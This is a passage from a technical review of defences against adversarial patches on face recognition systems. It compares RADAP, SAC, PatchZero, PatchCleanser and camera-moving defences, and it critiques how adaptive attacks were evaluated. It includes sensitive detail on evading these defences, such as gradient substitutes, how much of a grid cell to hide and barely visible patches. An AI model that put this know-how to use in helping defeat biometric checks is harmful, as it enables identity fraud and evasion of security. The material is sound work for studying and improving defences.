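The open-set results are closer to how face recognition unlocks a door or a phone, but they don't include the undefended model. They therefore show only how much adding split and fill worsens recognition of clean faces, not the effect of the whole defence. With the ArcFace MobileFaceNet, adding split and fill lowers the share of genuine pairs accepted from 98.20% to 98.03%. If the test used the usual 3,000 genuine pairs, that is 2,941 accepted instead of 2,946.

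The other two MobileFaceNets lose six and eight pairs, IResNet50 loses none and Swin-T loses four. These losses are small, but they add up in a busy system. Over 100,000 genuine attempts, 0.17 points adds about 170 rejections to the roughly 1,800 that the system would make with the segmenter alone.

The estimate of 170 rejections per 100,000 attempts is very rough. If the five lost pairs were independent chance events, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 50 to 390. The acceptance threshold adds uncertainty because it probably depends on three impostor pairs. If Liu and colleagues reset it after adding split and fill, a slightly higher threshold could account for all five lost pairs.

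Whether 170 rejections are too many depends on how common attacks are. Let $p$ be the share of attempts that are attacks, $c$ the added rejection rate for honest users, and $b$ the share of attacks that split and fill stops and that would otherwise succeed. The number of honest users rejected for each attack stopped is

$$\frac{(1-p)\,c}{p\,b}.$$

Take $c=0.0017$ from the test and assume a generous $b=0.9$.

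| Share of attempts that are attacks | Honest users rejected per attack stopped |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.9 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 19 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 190 |

If one attempt in 10,000 is an attack, the system turns away 19 honest users for each attack it stops. That may be a good tradeoff for a bank vault, or for a phone whose owner can type a code instead, but it is a poor one for a station gate, where every rejection holds up a queue. As attacks become rarer, the system stops fewer of them but rejects almost as many honest users, so even a tenth of a percentage point in the share of honest users rejected matters when attacks are rare.

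The trade-off is different for a camera looking for wanted people. There, a "genuine attempt" is a wanted person walking past, and a false rejection means the system misses someone who made no effort to hide. But wanted people probably wear patches more often than bank customers do, which favours the defence.

### NIST's measurements of masked faces

RADAP's tests are small, and it reports accuracy on clean faces without the defence for only one of its recognisers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which evaluates face recognition software that developers submit, has run much larger tests of occlusion. During the pandemic, its researchers digitally painted single-colour face masks onto existing photographs. This is very close to what a defence that finds and blanks out patches does to a face with a patch over the nose and mouth.

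In *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A*, Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020) tested 89 algorithms on 6.2 million images of a million people, comparing masked photographs from US border crossings with unmasked photographs from immigration applications. The threshold let through one impostor in 100,000, a hundred times stricter than in RADAP's open-set tests. The most accurate algorithms rejected about 0.3% of genuine travellers without masks and about 5% with the largest mask, which covered around 70% of the face. Other algorithms that rejected fewer than 1% of unmasked travellers rejected 20% to 50% of masked ones.

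A few months later, *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020) added 65 newer algorithms. The median error rate on masked faces had fallen by about a quarter, and some developers had cut theirs as much as tenfold. In the best cases, masks raised the false rejection rate from 0.3–0.5% to 2.4–5%. With masks, these algorithms were about as accurate as the best software had been on uncovered faces in mid-2017.

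NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* page, updated in March 2025, lists no later report in the mask series, but the evaluation continued. Neurotechnology's *FRTE Face Masks Effects* gives results from December 2023, when developers had submitted 263 algorithms. The lowest false rejection rate was 0.60% with masks and 0.13% without. These figures are second-hand, and Neurotechnology has an interest in them because it ranked third in the masked test. They also use a threshold that accepts one impostor in a million, ten times stricter than in 2020, and may average over different masks. A stricter threshold normally increases false rejections, so the improvement since 2020 is probably real. The best masked result still had more than four times the error rate of the best unmasked one.

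As in RADAP's open-set tests, accuracy on clean faces is a poor guide to how well a recogniser copes with missing pixels. In slides from NIST (2020), the same light-blue, medium-height mask raised one algorithm's false rejection rate from 0.4% to 2.4% and another's from 1% to 43%. An operator should therefore test a recogniser on blanked faces before putting a segmenter in front of it.

Mask height and colour both matter for the design of the defence. For the median newer algorithm, Ngan and colleagues found that a mask below the nose multiplied false rejections by about 6, one at the usual height by 20, and one reaching nearly to the eyes by 30. Split and fill can easily extend a respirator-shaped hole upwards by part of a 14-pixel cell, where the extra coverage increases false rejections. Many algorithms also made more errors with black and red masks than with light-blue and white ones.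 The cause is unknown, but the finding is a reason not to fill the hole with black just because it is the usual default.

When only the camera image had a mask, most algorithms accepted slightly fewer impostors than when neither photograph had one. This supports the view that blanking a patch does not in itself make impersonation easier. When both photographs had masks, however, most algorithms accepted 10 to 100 times as many impostors at the same threshold. A threshold meant to accept one impostor in 100,000 could then accept one in 1,000. The same could happen if a designer blanked the reference photograph too and kept the old threshold, although two algorithms had nearly constant false match rates whichever photographs were masked.

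NIST's figures may overstate how much blanking harms recognition, because they include cases in which the software failed to find or align the masked face. A patch segmenter blanks pixels only after those steps have succeeded. But Ngan and colleagues point out that trying again may not help a masked user if the algorithm always fails on such faces, and the same would be true of someone whose glasses set off the segmenter every time.

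Neither of the 2020 reports includes a test with the eyes hidden, which is the case that matters most for spectacle patches. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, still lists occlusion among the exceptions to the high accuracy of current software. But he also put a 2004 portrait of himself in a gallery with 12 million other people and searched it with photographs from other years, using algorithms from about 2023. A photograph of him in sunglasses returned the portrait in first place with a high score. This suggests that a strong recogniser can sometimes identify a person whose eyes are hidden, even in a very large gallery, though one man's photograph is not enough to estimate an error rate.

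## Attacks that know about the segmenter

Split and fill lowers RADAP's accuracy on spectacles by nearly seven points when the attacker has optimised the patch against the recogniser alone. Liu and colleagues accept this loss to protect against an attacker who also has a copy of the segmenter. They assume the copy has leaked, which is sensible for software that may run on thousands of phones or door locks. An attacker with this copy can run an adaptive attack, which optimises one patch against the recogniser and its defence together.

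### How a hard cut-off hides the gradient

The segmenter is a neural network, so small, well-chosen changes to its input can alter its output, just as they can with a recogniser. If $\hat M(x)$ is the mask predicted for image $x$, and the system fills masked pixels with black, the recogniser receives

$$x'=x\odot(1-\hat M(x)).$$

The image appears twice in this formula, so a patch pixel can affect the match score in two ways. If the segmenter leaves it unmasked, it reaches the recogniser directly. It can also change the mask, and so change which other pixels reach the recogniser.

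An attacker who simply applies PGD to the whole system gets no useful gradient. Once the segmenter has found the patch, its pixels are black whatever their original colour, so they have no direct effect. They also appear to have no effect on the mask, because the cut-off at 0.5 removes the gradient, as it does in PatchZero. Colour changes can still alter the mask, however. A slight change that lowers a pixel's probability from 0.93 to 0.92 leaves the mask as it was, but about forty more like it would uncover the pixel.

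The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls gradients "shattered" when they are missing or wrong because some step of the computation is not differentiable. This is one form of gradient masking, in which a defence resists gradient attacks mainly because they have no useful gradient to follow. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at one leading machine-learning conference and circumvented seven.

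One of their techniques was BPDA, the smooth substitution that PatchZero also uses in training. With it, the drop from 0.93 to 0.92 counts as slight progress. If accuracy then collapses, the defence's earlier score was due to the missing gradient. If accuracy holds up, the defence may be robust or the substitute may have misdirected the attack, and the evaluator cannot determine which from the score alone.

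### RADAP with and without split and fill

Liu and colleagues ran their adaptive test on closed-set evasion, with MobileFaceNet as the recogniser. They used PGD and replaced the segmenter's cut-off with a sigmoid. For LGS, which has no segmenter, they computed gradients as if the filter left the image unchanged. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the change from the ordinary attack in brackets.

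| Defence | Spectacles | Sticker | Respirator | Rectangles | F-mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGS | 18.09 (−29.17) | 25.11 (−35.64) | 0.00 (−13.35) | 28.47 (−26.43) | 9.53 (−12.87) |
| SAC | 14.42 (−16.34) | 88.88 (−1.78) | 69.83 (−9.41) | 85.37 (−3.61) | 26.29 (+4.46) |
| RADAP without split and fill | 16.45 (−74.94) | 71.90 (−20.65) | 4.61 (−82.85) | 61.38 (−30.73) | 26.40 (−52.46) |
| RADAP with split and fill | 82.85 (−1.87) | 91.15 (−0.13) | 81.81 (−1.74) | 89.76 (−0.21) | 69.75 (−0.04) |

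The segmenter alone gives little protection against an attacker who knows about it. On respirators, accuracy falls from 87.46% to 4.61%, close to the recogniser's 0% with no defence. Split and fill brings accuracy back to 81.81%.

SAC keeps 69.83% on respirators, where RADAP's segmenter alone almost fails. Shape completion should help with a large, solid patch. SAC's segmenter was also trained on patches made to evade it, a stage that RADAP's training lacks. This extra training probably explains part of the gap, if Liu and colleagues followed the full SAC procedure.

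The comparison with PatchCleanser is less useful because its accuracy is the same as under the ordinary attack, to the second decimal place, for every shape. Liu and colleagues attribute this to PatchCleanser not obscuring gradients, but identical figures on randomly drawn shapes suggest that they reused the first results. An attacker who knew about PatchCleanser could try to make the classifier give the same wrong name under every mask, which is a different objective from fooling it once. DOA's figures are also identical, but this is reasonable because DOA is only a recogniser with different training, and the ordinary attack already targets all of it.

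Taken at face value, the results make split and fill worthwhile even if most attackers know nothing about the segmenter. Let $q$ be the share of attackers who know about it. On spectacles, accuracy is $91.39-74.94q$ without split and fill and $84.72-1.87q$ with it, so split and fill raises accuracy once $q$ exceeds about 9%. The threshold is 5% for respirators, 6% for stickers, 7% for rectangles and 17% for F-masks.

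This protection depends on the number of grid cells, which Liu and colleagues varied under the adaptive attack. With the default of eight cells per side, the attacker must hide 93% of the pixels in a fully covered cell to keep that cell visible. With sixteen per side, 86% is enough. Liu and colleagues do not state whether they chose eight using the validation photographs or the test photographs. If they used the test photographs, the figure of 82.85% makes the defense look slightly better than it is.

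### Doubts about the attack

Split and fill also applies a hard threshold to the number of marked pixels in each cell, so an attacker who cuts that number from 120 to 60 does not change the final mask. The gradient through this step is zero, as it is at the segmenter's cut-off. Liu and colleagues describe a smooth substitute for the segmenter's cut-off but not for the threshold on the cell count.

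This matters because their attack may not have targeted the complete defence. They may have computed the patches against the segmenter and recogniser and added split and fill afterwards. Hiding more of the patch would then have gained the attack nothing once the exposed part was enough to fool the recogniser. It might have hidden only 80% of a cell, while an attacker who knew the rule would have tried for 93%. Or they may have kept split and fill in place during the attack without a substitute, which would have cut off the gradient through the mask. They may also have passed the gradient straight through the cells as if the step were not there, which would be a fairer test, but the paper doesn't mention it.

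With split and fill, the adaptive attack lowers accuracy by less than two points on every shape, and by only 0.04 points, or about three faces, on F-masks. Either a robust defence or a badly aimed attack would produce this pattern, so the scores don't distinguish between them.

Liu and colleagues present split and fill as a remedy for obfuscated gradients. It gives the attacker a harder task, hiding 93% of a cell instead of half. But it also adds a second step with no usable gradient, and their test doesn't separate the two effects.

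SAC's result on F-masks is a further reason for doubt. Its accuracy rises from 21.83% under the ordinary attack to 26.29% under the adaptive one. A well-run adaptive attack should be at least as effective as the ordinary one, because an attacker who knows about the defence can still use the ordinary patch. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the difference is roughly six times its standard error, assuming about 7,200 test photographs, as estimated from the clean-face results. A change of recogniser is also unlikely, since SAC's accuracy on clean faces is 92.97% in both comparisons.

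The most likely explanation is that the sigmoid gave the attack poor gradient directions. SAC already fails on most F-masks because shape completion cannot fit a square to them, so the attacker gains little by deceiving the segmenter as well. Trying to do so anyway may weaken the pattern that fools the recogniser.

Liu, Levine and colleagues had similar trouble when they attacked their own shape completion. Their strongest attack used a straight-through estimator, which computes the gradient as if a threshold passed its input on unchanged. They expected a smoother formula to work better, but it weakened the attack, probably because the formula was an approximation, so the attack was optimising a slightly different function. They also tried to send gradients through SAC's search over tolerances. In most settings this made the attack less successful than treating the search as non-differentiable,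 by up to 7 points of mean average precision.

Xu and colleagues believe that a sigmoid gives a stronger attack than SAC's straight-through estimator, but they could not compare the two on SAC because its code was not yet available. The best choice may well depend on the defence. A steep sigmoid closely matches the cut-off but is nearly flat wherever the segmenter is confident, so the gradient almost disappears again, while a gentle sigmoid has a useful slope everywhere but matches the cut-off poorly. Liu and colleagues do not report how steep their sigmoid is.

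In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen published defences whose designers had attempted adaptive evaluations. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and they conclude that evaluators must tune adaptive attacks to each defence rather than automate them. RADAP's evaluation falls short of this standard because it applies the same general substitution to both SAC and RADAP, and describes no attack designed for the step on which RADAP's robustness depends.

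### Tests that would settle the question

The most important missing test is an attack that uses smooth substitutes for both the cell count and the cut-off. The evaluator should try several substitutes and count a face as defended only if it survives every resulting attack and the ordinary attack. For SAC on F-masks, this rule would give an accuracy of at most 21.83%.

It would also help to know how much of each patch the attack hid. If 60% of the pixels in a typical patch cell stayed marked, an attacker would have to improve the attack greatly to get below 15 marked pixels. If only 10%, or about 20 pixels, stayed marked, a slightly better attack might break the defence. Liu and colleagues show a few example masks but don't report how many pixels stayed marked.

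The attack should also have enough steps and a loose enough cap on colour changes. RADAP's default is 100 steps with a cap of 0.3 on each colour change, whereas SAC used 200 steps and no cap. Fooling two networks at once is harder than fooling one, so 100 steps may be too few. A simple check is to keep adding steps until accuracy stops falling. Raising the cap should make the attack at least as strong, so if accuracy rises, the optimisation has gone wrong.

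An attack without gradients would give independent evidence. Kaznacheev and colleagues made their forehead patch by querying a recogniser about 10,000 times or more, and the same kind of search could use the scores of a defended system. It would not need a differentiable substitute for any threshold. If it did more damage than the gradient attack, that would show the gradient attack had been too weak.

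All these attacks are designed to keep the patch from being occluded. An evader also benefits when the defense blanks too much of the face, so an evaluator should check whether a patch can make the segmenter mark the eyes or nose. A complete evaluation would also include open-set recognition and impersonation, which RADAP's adaptive test omits.

### Training against informed attackers

PatchZero's second training stage prepares its segmenter for adaptive attacks. The next table gives the trained system's accuracy in per cent. The patches cover 2% of each ImageNet photograph and 9% of each aerial scene.

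| Images and attack | No defence | Ordinary attack | Adaptive attack | True mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, PGD | 14.35 | 75.60 | 55.46 | 81.42 |
| ImageNet, Auto-PGD | 9.40 | 76.80 | 70.02 | 81.34 |
| Aerial scenes, PGD | 3.0 | 87.5 | 81.2 | 87.8 |
| Aerial scenes, Auto-PGD | 1.7 | 85.0 | 76.4 | 87.2 |

The adaptive attacks still reduce accuracy, especially on ImageNet, where PGD lowers it by about 20 points with a patch that covers only 2% of the image. Xu and colleagues attribute the larger loss on ImageNet to its more varied images. If they are right, aligned faces should be easier to defend, because they resemble one another far more than ImageNet photographs do, but the paper includes no tests on faces.

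The ImageNet results are also relevant to RADAP's cap. The PGD attack could change a pixel by the full range from 0 to 1, and Auto-PGD by at most 0.3. The ordinary versions of the two attacks gave almost the same accuracy, but the adaptive version of PGD lowered accuracy by nearly 15 points more than that of Auto-PGD. On aerial scenes, however, Auto-PGD was the stronger attack, so the cap cannot be the only difference that matters.

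Xu and colleagues do not report how a segmenter with only the first stage of training performs under adaptive attack. SAC gives better evidence that the extra training itself helps, since its second phase more than doubled the detector's score on everyday photographs with 100-pixel patches. With shape completion added, the score reached 44.0% under adaptive attack, compared with 45.0% under ordinary attack. On overhead images, the scores were 22.1% and 23.2%. These small drops are more convincing than RADAP's because SAC tried several attacks and reported the strongest.

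Adversarial training would probably work well with split and fill, though Liu and colleagues did not try the combination. An attacker has to hide 93% of a fully covered cell from the segmenter to defeat split and fill. On aerial scenes, PatchZero's segmenter still found 98.8% of patch pixels under adaptive attack. A face segmenter that found even half that share would leave a wide margin.

### Patches that are barely visible

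An attacker who knows that defences look for conspicuous patterns may not need to know which defence is in use. *IAP* (Dutta and Zhang, 2025) makes patches that people can hardly see. It chooses a place that affects the classifier's output and is busy enough to hide changes. It then penalises visible differences and alters the brightness of each pixel while keeping its basic colour. In a study of 28 people with a background in machine learning, participants picked out the altered picture 4.2% of the time, compared with 94.5% for a faint PGD patch.

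Dutta and Zhang computed low-visibility patches covering 14% of each ImageNet photograph to make a classifier label it a toaster, then passed the finished images through six defences. All the patches succeeded against SAC, and at least 78.6% succeeded against each of the other five defences. Four other attacks had success rates of 2.7% to 11.6% against SAC. The most successful of these, the PGD patch, could change each pixel by at most 16 of the 255 brightness levels. A small change is therefore not enough to get past SAC, and the low-visibility patches probably succeeded because they followed the texture and colour of the picture.

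Dutta and Zhang optimised the patches against the undefended classifier and never used SAC's gradients, so this was not an adaptive attack. That makes the result worrying, because even a segmenter kept secret from the attacker would have given no protection. Adding split and fill would not help either if the segmenter marked fewer than 15 pixels in each cell.

It is less clear how well such patches would evade a face segmenter. Dutta and Zhang also attacked face classifiers, with average success rates of 94.5% to 99.4%, but they tested no defence on faces and did not test PatchZero or RADAP on any images. Patches should be harder to hide on smooth skin than in a busy photograph, and their measurements partly support this. For three of the four networks, the face patches scored higher than the ImageNet patches on a standard measure of perceptual difference. With the larger of the two transformers,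 the scores were 0.28 for faces and 0.07 for ImageNet.

RADAP's segmenter may also have an advantage over SAC's because it is trained on fainter patches. Liu, Levine and colleagues note that a defender can train SAC on fainter patches too. But a segmenter trained to detect very slight changes would probably raise more false alarms on make-up, shadows and compressed images.

The danger is greatest where users submit image files, as in some remote identity checks. Given the printing and scanning errors that Sharif and colleagues measured, a barely visible pattern would probably have to be made more conspicuous to survive being printed and photographed.

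### What PatchCleanser guarantees

A defence's accuracy under a particular attack is only an upper limit on its worst-case accuracy, because a better attack may exist. A certificate gives a lower limit. PatchCleanser proves that, for certain images, the classifier will return the correct label whatever pattern the attacker puts in the patch.

Xiang and colleagues certify a clean image if the model classifies it correctly under every possible pair of PatchCleanser's masks. The certification covers attacks whose patch is no larger than the defender planned for.

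1. It applies each mask alone and records the answers. One mask covers the whole patch and leaves only unaltered pixels, so its answer is right. If all the answers agree, they must all be right.
2. If they disagree, the program checks each minority answer by leaving its mask in place and adding every other mask in turn. It accepts the answer only if nothing changes. A wrong answer always fails, because one of the added masks covers the patch, and the classifier names the clean image correctly under any two masks.
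3. If the right answer is in the minority, the mask that covers the patch will pass this check. If no minority answer passes, the majority answer is the right one.

This argument holds however the attacker computed the pattern, so having a copy of the defence does not help him. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports that PatchCleanser classifies 83.9% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly and certifies 62.1% against a square patch that covers 2% of the image. The certified figure is well below RADAP's 82.85%, but no future attack within the stated limits can lower it.

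The guarantee takes a lot of computation because the classifier must process many masked copies of each image. In Xu and colleagues' timing test, PatchCleanser took 758 minutes to process the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, compared with 12 for PatchZero and 8 for the classifier alone. PatchCleanser therefore took about 0.9 seconds per image, which would be tolerable at a door but probably too slow for crowd surveillance.

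Large face patches are hard to certify against because the recogniser must give the right answer with two masks in place. If each mask is large enough to cover a respirator that hides half the image, two of them can hide the entire face, so the defence would certify nobody. A wide, short mask is more practical for spectacles. One 80 pixels wide and 25 high covers 16% of an aligned face, but the recogniser would still have to identify people with a second area of that size missing.

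Splitting a patch into several stickers quickly increases the number of mask combinations the defender must check. Suppose 36 mask positions are enough for one small sticker. Two stickers that may be anywhere require two masks, which gives 630 pairs of different positions. The certificate then requires the right answer under every combination of two such pairs, masking up to four areas of the face. The guarantee no longer applies if the attacker uses more stickers than the defender planned for.

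Xiang and colleagues state PatchCleanser's certificate for image classification, and Liu and colleagues leave the defence out of their open-set tests. The proof requires a fixed list of answers, but a face verifier with one reference photograph and one threshold has such a list: "accept" and "reject". The same proof would therefore certify that the system accepts a genuine user if his clean photograph scored above the threshold under every pair of masks, and that it rejects an impostor if his score stayed below the threshold under every pair.

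Rejections should be easier to certify than acceptances, so such a certificate would probably protect better against impersonation than against evasion. Its value would depend on how many genuine users could still pass a threshold strict enough to keep impostors out when two parts of the face were hidden.

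## Tests by other groups: three-dimensional faces, printed patches and inpainting

Most of the evidence so far on segmenters and faces comes from Liu and colleagues, who designed RADAP, chose the test patches and ran the competing defences themselves. A group based at Tsinghua University has also tested SAC and PatchZero on faces, but it too was presenting its own defence. *Embodied Active Defense* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced EAD, which moves the camera instead of blanking the patch. *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presented a successor, REIN-EAD, reprinted the earlier results for SAC and PatchZero, and added more attacks. Neither paper tests RADAP.

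### Rendered faces

In RADAP's tests, the patch lies flat on a photograph taken from one angle. To view the same patch from several angles, Wu and colleagues used EG3D, an image-generating network, to rebuild photographs from the CelebA collection as three-dimensional faces. EG3D rendered a new 112-by-112-pixel image for each camera angle, and they projected the patch onto it in perspective. The patch was a pair of glasses covering 8% of the image.

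The recogniser is IResNet-50, trained with ArcFace on real photographs. Without a defence, it judges only 88.86% of 2,000 clean pairs correctly, which is poor for such a strong network. The rendering may be part of the cause, since rendered views have an average cosine similarity of only 0.58 to the original photographs. However, the same recogniser scores above 98% in the paper's separate test of camera angles, and Wu and colleagues do not explain the difference. The gaps between defences are therefore more informative than the accuracy figures.

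Each attack ran for 150 steps on 100 pairs of faces. MIM is a gradient attack like PGD, but each step carries over part of the previous one. EoT averages over random changes such as rotation and lighting, which makes the pattern more robust to them. GenAP and Face3DAdv search through the inputs of an image-generating network instead of adjusting pixels directly, so their patches tend to look like parts of a face. Face3DAdv also allows for camera angles of up to 15 degrees.

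Wu and colleagues trained two versions of the segmenter. They trained the first on patches filled with random noise, to match EAD, which was also trained without real attacks, and the enhanced version on patches made with EoT. SAC and PatchZero both used SAC's trained segmenter, but only SAC added shape completion. The "PatchZero" in these tests lacks the PSPNet and joint training that Xu and colleagues used. The recogniser was not trained on faces with holes, although such training made a large difference in RADAP's component tests.

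### How SAC and PatchZero performed

The table gives clean accuracy and the attacker's success rate as percentages. The success rates are rounded because one pair changes them by about a percentage point.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Impersonation, MIM | Impersonation, GenAP | Impersonation, Face3DAdv | Evasion, MIM | Evasion, GenAP | Evasion, Face3DAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.86 | 100 | 99 | 89 or 98 | 100 | 99 | 89 or 98 |
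| SAC, noise | 86.83 | 6 | 68 | 65 | 73 | 93 | 79 |
| PatchZero, noise | 87.58 | 4 | 59 | 46 | 7 | 58 | 57 |
| SAC, enhanced | 80.55 | 3 | 19 | 22 | 79 | 80 | 86 |
| PatchZero, enhanced | 85.85 | 3 | 19 | 27 | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| EAD | 90.45 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 0 | 2 | 14 |
| REIN-EAD | 89.03 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 1 | 5 | 14 |

The noise-trained segmenter works well on MIM's noisy patches but often fails on GenAP's face-like ones. With PatchZero, GenAP succeeds in 59% of impersonations and MIM in 4%. Training the segmenter on EoT patches lowers GenAP's rate to 19%, even though EoT works on pixels and doesn't produce face-like patterns. The enhanced rows are the fairer test of the approach, since anyone installing a segmenter would train it on real attacks.

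Natural-looking patterns are also hard to defend against outside face recognition. In Yang and colleagues' simulated driving scenes, the enhanced PatchZero kept a car detector's average precision at 75% to 76% against three attacks. Against AdvCaT, whose patterns imitate ordinary camouflage, average precision was 41%, hardly better than the 39% with no defence.

The segmenters also reduced accuracy on clean faces more than in RADAP's tests. The enhanced PatchZero lost 3.01 points, or about 60 of the 2,000 pairs, while RADAP's segmenter lost 0.09 points with a recogniser trained on faces with holes. Some of the difference probably comes from that training and some from false alarms on rendered faces, but Wu and colleagues do not report how often the segmenter marked a patch on a clean face.

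The impersonation and evasion labels are inconsistent, which limits how far the success rates can be trusted. For Face3DAdv with no defence, the main tables in both papers give 89% for impersonation and 98% for evasion, while the tables sorted by patch size give the reverse. The EAD paper also swaps EAD's figures of 7% and 14% between tables. The labels for SAC and PatchZero are consistent throughout, and they fit the papers' explanation of why SAC does badly under evasion.

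The unrounded rates are also odd, because they include 6.89% and 73.46%, while 100 pairs should give whole percentages. These match 6 successes out of 87 and 72 out of 98, so the researchers probably left out pairs that the defended system already got wrong before the attack. If so, PatchZero's 7% under MIM evasion excludes 13 genuine pairs that it rejected without any attack, so 19 of the 100 wearers went unrecognised in total.

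With so few pairs, EAD's lead over the enhanced PatchZero is uncertain in some tests. Under Face3DAdv evasion, about 13 attacks succeeded against EAD (14%) and about 20 against the enhanced PatchZero (20%), and the 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from roughly 8% to 22% and from 14% to 29%. The lead is much clearer under impersonation, where the rates are 7% and 27%.

### Better segmentation and worse recognition

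Enhanced training makes SAC much better at stopping impersonation but slightly worse at stopping evasion. Under Face3DAdv, impersonation success falls from 65% to 22%, while evasion success rises from 79% to 86%. Both papers attribute the rise to over-masking. The enhanced segmenter finds more of the patch, but the completed mask is then more likely to cover the eyes and nose. When it does, the recogniser cannot identify the wearer, which can stop impersonation but helps evasion.

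The papers support this with an example image but do not report how often it happened. Their results for PatchZero are stronger evidence, because PatchZero uses the same segmenter. Without shape completion, the enhanced segmenter reduces evasion from 86% to 20% under Face3DAdv and from 79% to 6% under MIM. Better segmentation evidently helps against evasion as long as the program does not enlarge the mask into squares.

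This result agrees with the worked example on spectacles, in which SAC, given a perfect segmentation, blacked out about four fifths of the face. It also supports Liu and colleagues' finding that SAC does badly on spectacle-shaped patches, and it comes from researchers with no stake in RADAP.

Shape completion is costly on clean faces as well. The enhanced SAC loses 8.31 points of clean accuracy, compared with 3.01 for PatchZero. A false alarm that stays a small hole in PatchZero can become a large one in SAC. (Wu and colleagues do not mention whether their PatchZero widens the mask by a few pixels or fills it with the mean colour, as the original does, but neither step could plausibly account for gaps this large.)

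### Larger patches and other camera angles

Both papers also report tests with larger patches, covering 10% and 12% of the image. The next table gives Face3DAdv's success rates as percentages, again rounded.

| Defence | Impersonation, 8% | 10% | 12% | Evasion, 8% | 10% | 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, noise | 65 | 63 | 66 | 79 | 92 | 93 |
| PatchZero, noise | 46 | 59 | 58 | 57 | 66 | 76 |
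| SAC, enhanced | 22 | 17 | 19 | 86 | 87 | 88 |
| PatchZero, enhanced | 27 | 31 | 28 | 20 | 26 | 31 |
| EAD | 7 | 8 | 10 | 14 | 17 | 35 |
| REIN-EAD | 7 | 9 | 16 | 14 | 15 | 34 |

A larger patch makes little difference to impersonation with the enhanced segmenters, because blanking removes the attacker's pattern whatever its size. PatchZero's evasion rate rises from 20% to 31%, as expected when more of the face is blanked.

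At 12%, the enhanced PatchZero does at least as well against evasion as either version of the group's own defence. Wu and colleagues say the success rate of attacks on EAD stays notably low as patches grow. This is true for impersonation but hard to reconcile with the results for evasion, where the rate rises from 14% to 35%.

Changing the camera angle had little effect on the segmenters. At angles of up to 15 degrees either way, Face3DAdv evaded the noise-trained SAC in 74% to 75% of cases and PatchZero in 49% to 52%, whether the camera moved sideways, up and down, or both. The test did not include the enhanced versions.

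Wu and colleagues also varied the number of attack steps and found that SAC and PatchZero did worse against patches made with fewer steps, which are fainter. An attacker might therefore do better by stopping early. RADAP's training includes a few such faint patches, but Liu and colleagues do not test whether including them helps.

### Informed attackers and borrowed patches

Wu and colleagues used a straight-through estimator for adaptive attacks on the segmenters, as SAC's designers had. The attacks' success rate against the enhanced PatchZero rose to 61% for impersonation and 69% for evasion. Against the enhanced SAC, it was 52% for impersonation and 85% for evasion.

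Yang and colleagues later tried more adaptive attacks and reported the worst result for each defence. Attacks on the enhanced PatchZero succeeded in 99% of impersonations and 98% of evasions. The only adaptive attack on segmenters they describe is the straight-through method, so it is unclear which attack produced these results. But they are similar to the results for RADAP's segmenter without split and fill, where accuracy fell below 20% on spectacles. Two groups have now found that, on faces, a segmenter alone gives little protection from an attacker who has a copy of it. Neither Tsinghua paper tests a correction like split and fill.

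Even in these tests, an adaptive attack can be poorly designed. Against the noise-trained SAC, 48% of adaptive impersonation attacks succeeded, compared with 65% of ordinary ones with Face3DAdv. Yang and colleagues' worst-case figures avoid this problem.

The comparison is less strict for the group's own defence, REIN-EAD. Following the gradient through four camera positions takes nearly 90 gigabytes of memory without a memory-saving technique. Even with that technique, Yang and colleagues could not attack all 16 steps at once, so they attacked parts of the defence separately or averaged over random camera movements. Attacks on REIN-EAD had low success rates in this comparison, 7% for impersonation and 14% for evasion, but this may be partly due to the difficulty of attacking the whole defence.

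Yang and colleagues also computed Face3DAdv patches on a different recogniser, to imitate an attacker without access to the target recogniser. With no defence, these patches achieved 28% impersonation and 44% evasion. The four segmentation defences cut impersonation to between 6% and 11%, but evasion stayed between 41% and 51%. On these figures, blanking out a patch made on another recogniser prevents recognition about as often as leaving the patch visible.

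The evasion figures warrant caution because the enhanced PatchZero allowed 51% evasion with patches made for another recogniser but only 20% with patches made for the actual recogniser, which should be more effective. The unrounded rates are consistent with 29 successes in 57 pairs and 20 in 98, respectively. The two tests must have differed in some other way that the paper does not identify.

### Moving the camera and the time it takes

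EAD keeps every part of the image. It takes a first view of the face, chooses how to turn the camera, takes another view and combines all the views so far into one embedding. The camera can turn about 20 degrees to either side and 14 degrees up or down. EAD uses four views and REIN-EAD up to 16.

Extra views alone do not stop a patch designed for several angles. When Wu and colleagues moved the camera at random and pooled the views with an ordinary recogniser, Face3DAdv succeeded in 77% of impersonations, while the other attacks succeeded in 4% to 8%. A network trained to combine the views reduced Face3DAdv's rate to 31%, and learning which views to take reduced it to 11%. Random movement also raised clean accuracy to 90.38%, almost matching EAD's 90.45%, so the extra views explain nearly all of EAD's advantage on clean faces.

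A door camera could imitate this by prompting the visitor to turn his head. This is harder with a fixed camera in a crowd and impossible with a single uploaded photograph, but a segmenter would still work on the photograph.

On an Nvidia RTX 3090 Ti GPU, the reported time per face is 8.10 milliseconds for DOA, which is only a recogniser, 11.88 for PatchZero and 26.43 for SAC. The segmenter therefore adds about 4 milliseconds, and shape completion, which runs on the CPU, adds roughly another 15. SAC, the slowest of the three, could still process nearly 40 faces a second.

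The table lists 11.51 milliseconds for both EAD and REIN-EAD, but this seems to be the time for one view. Yang and colleagues attribute 8.13 milliseconds of it to the recogniser, almost exactly what DOA needs for a single image. If so, sixteen views would take about 184 milliseconds, plus the time to move the camera. Training took 104 GPU hours for the segmenter, 175 for EAD and 188 for REIN-EAD.

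### Regenerating the hidden region

A defence can fill the patch area with a plausible picture of what the patch was covering, instead of leaving a hole. *DiffPAD*, by Fu, Zhang and colleagues, does this with a diffusion model, a network that builds an image by removing noise in many small steps. It uses the same model to find the patch, so it needs neither a trained segmenter nor examples of attacks.

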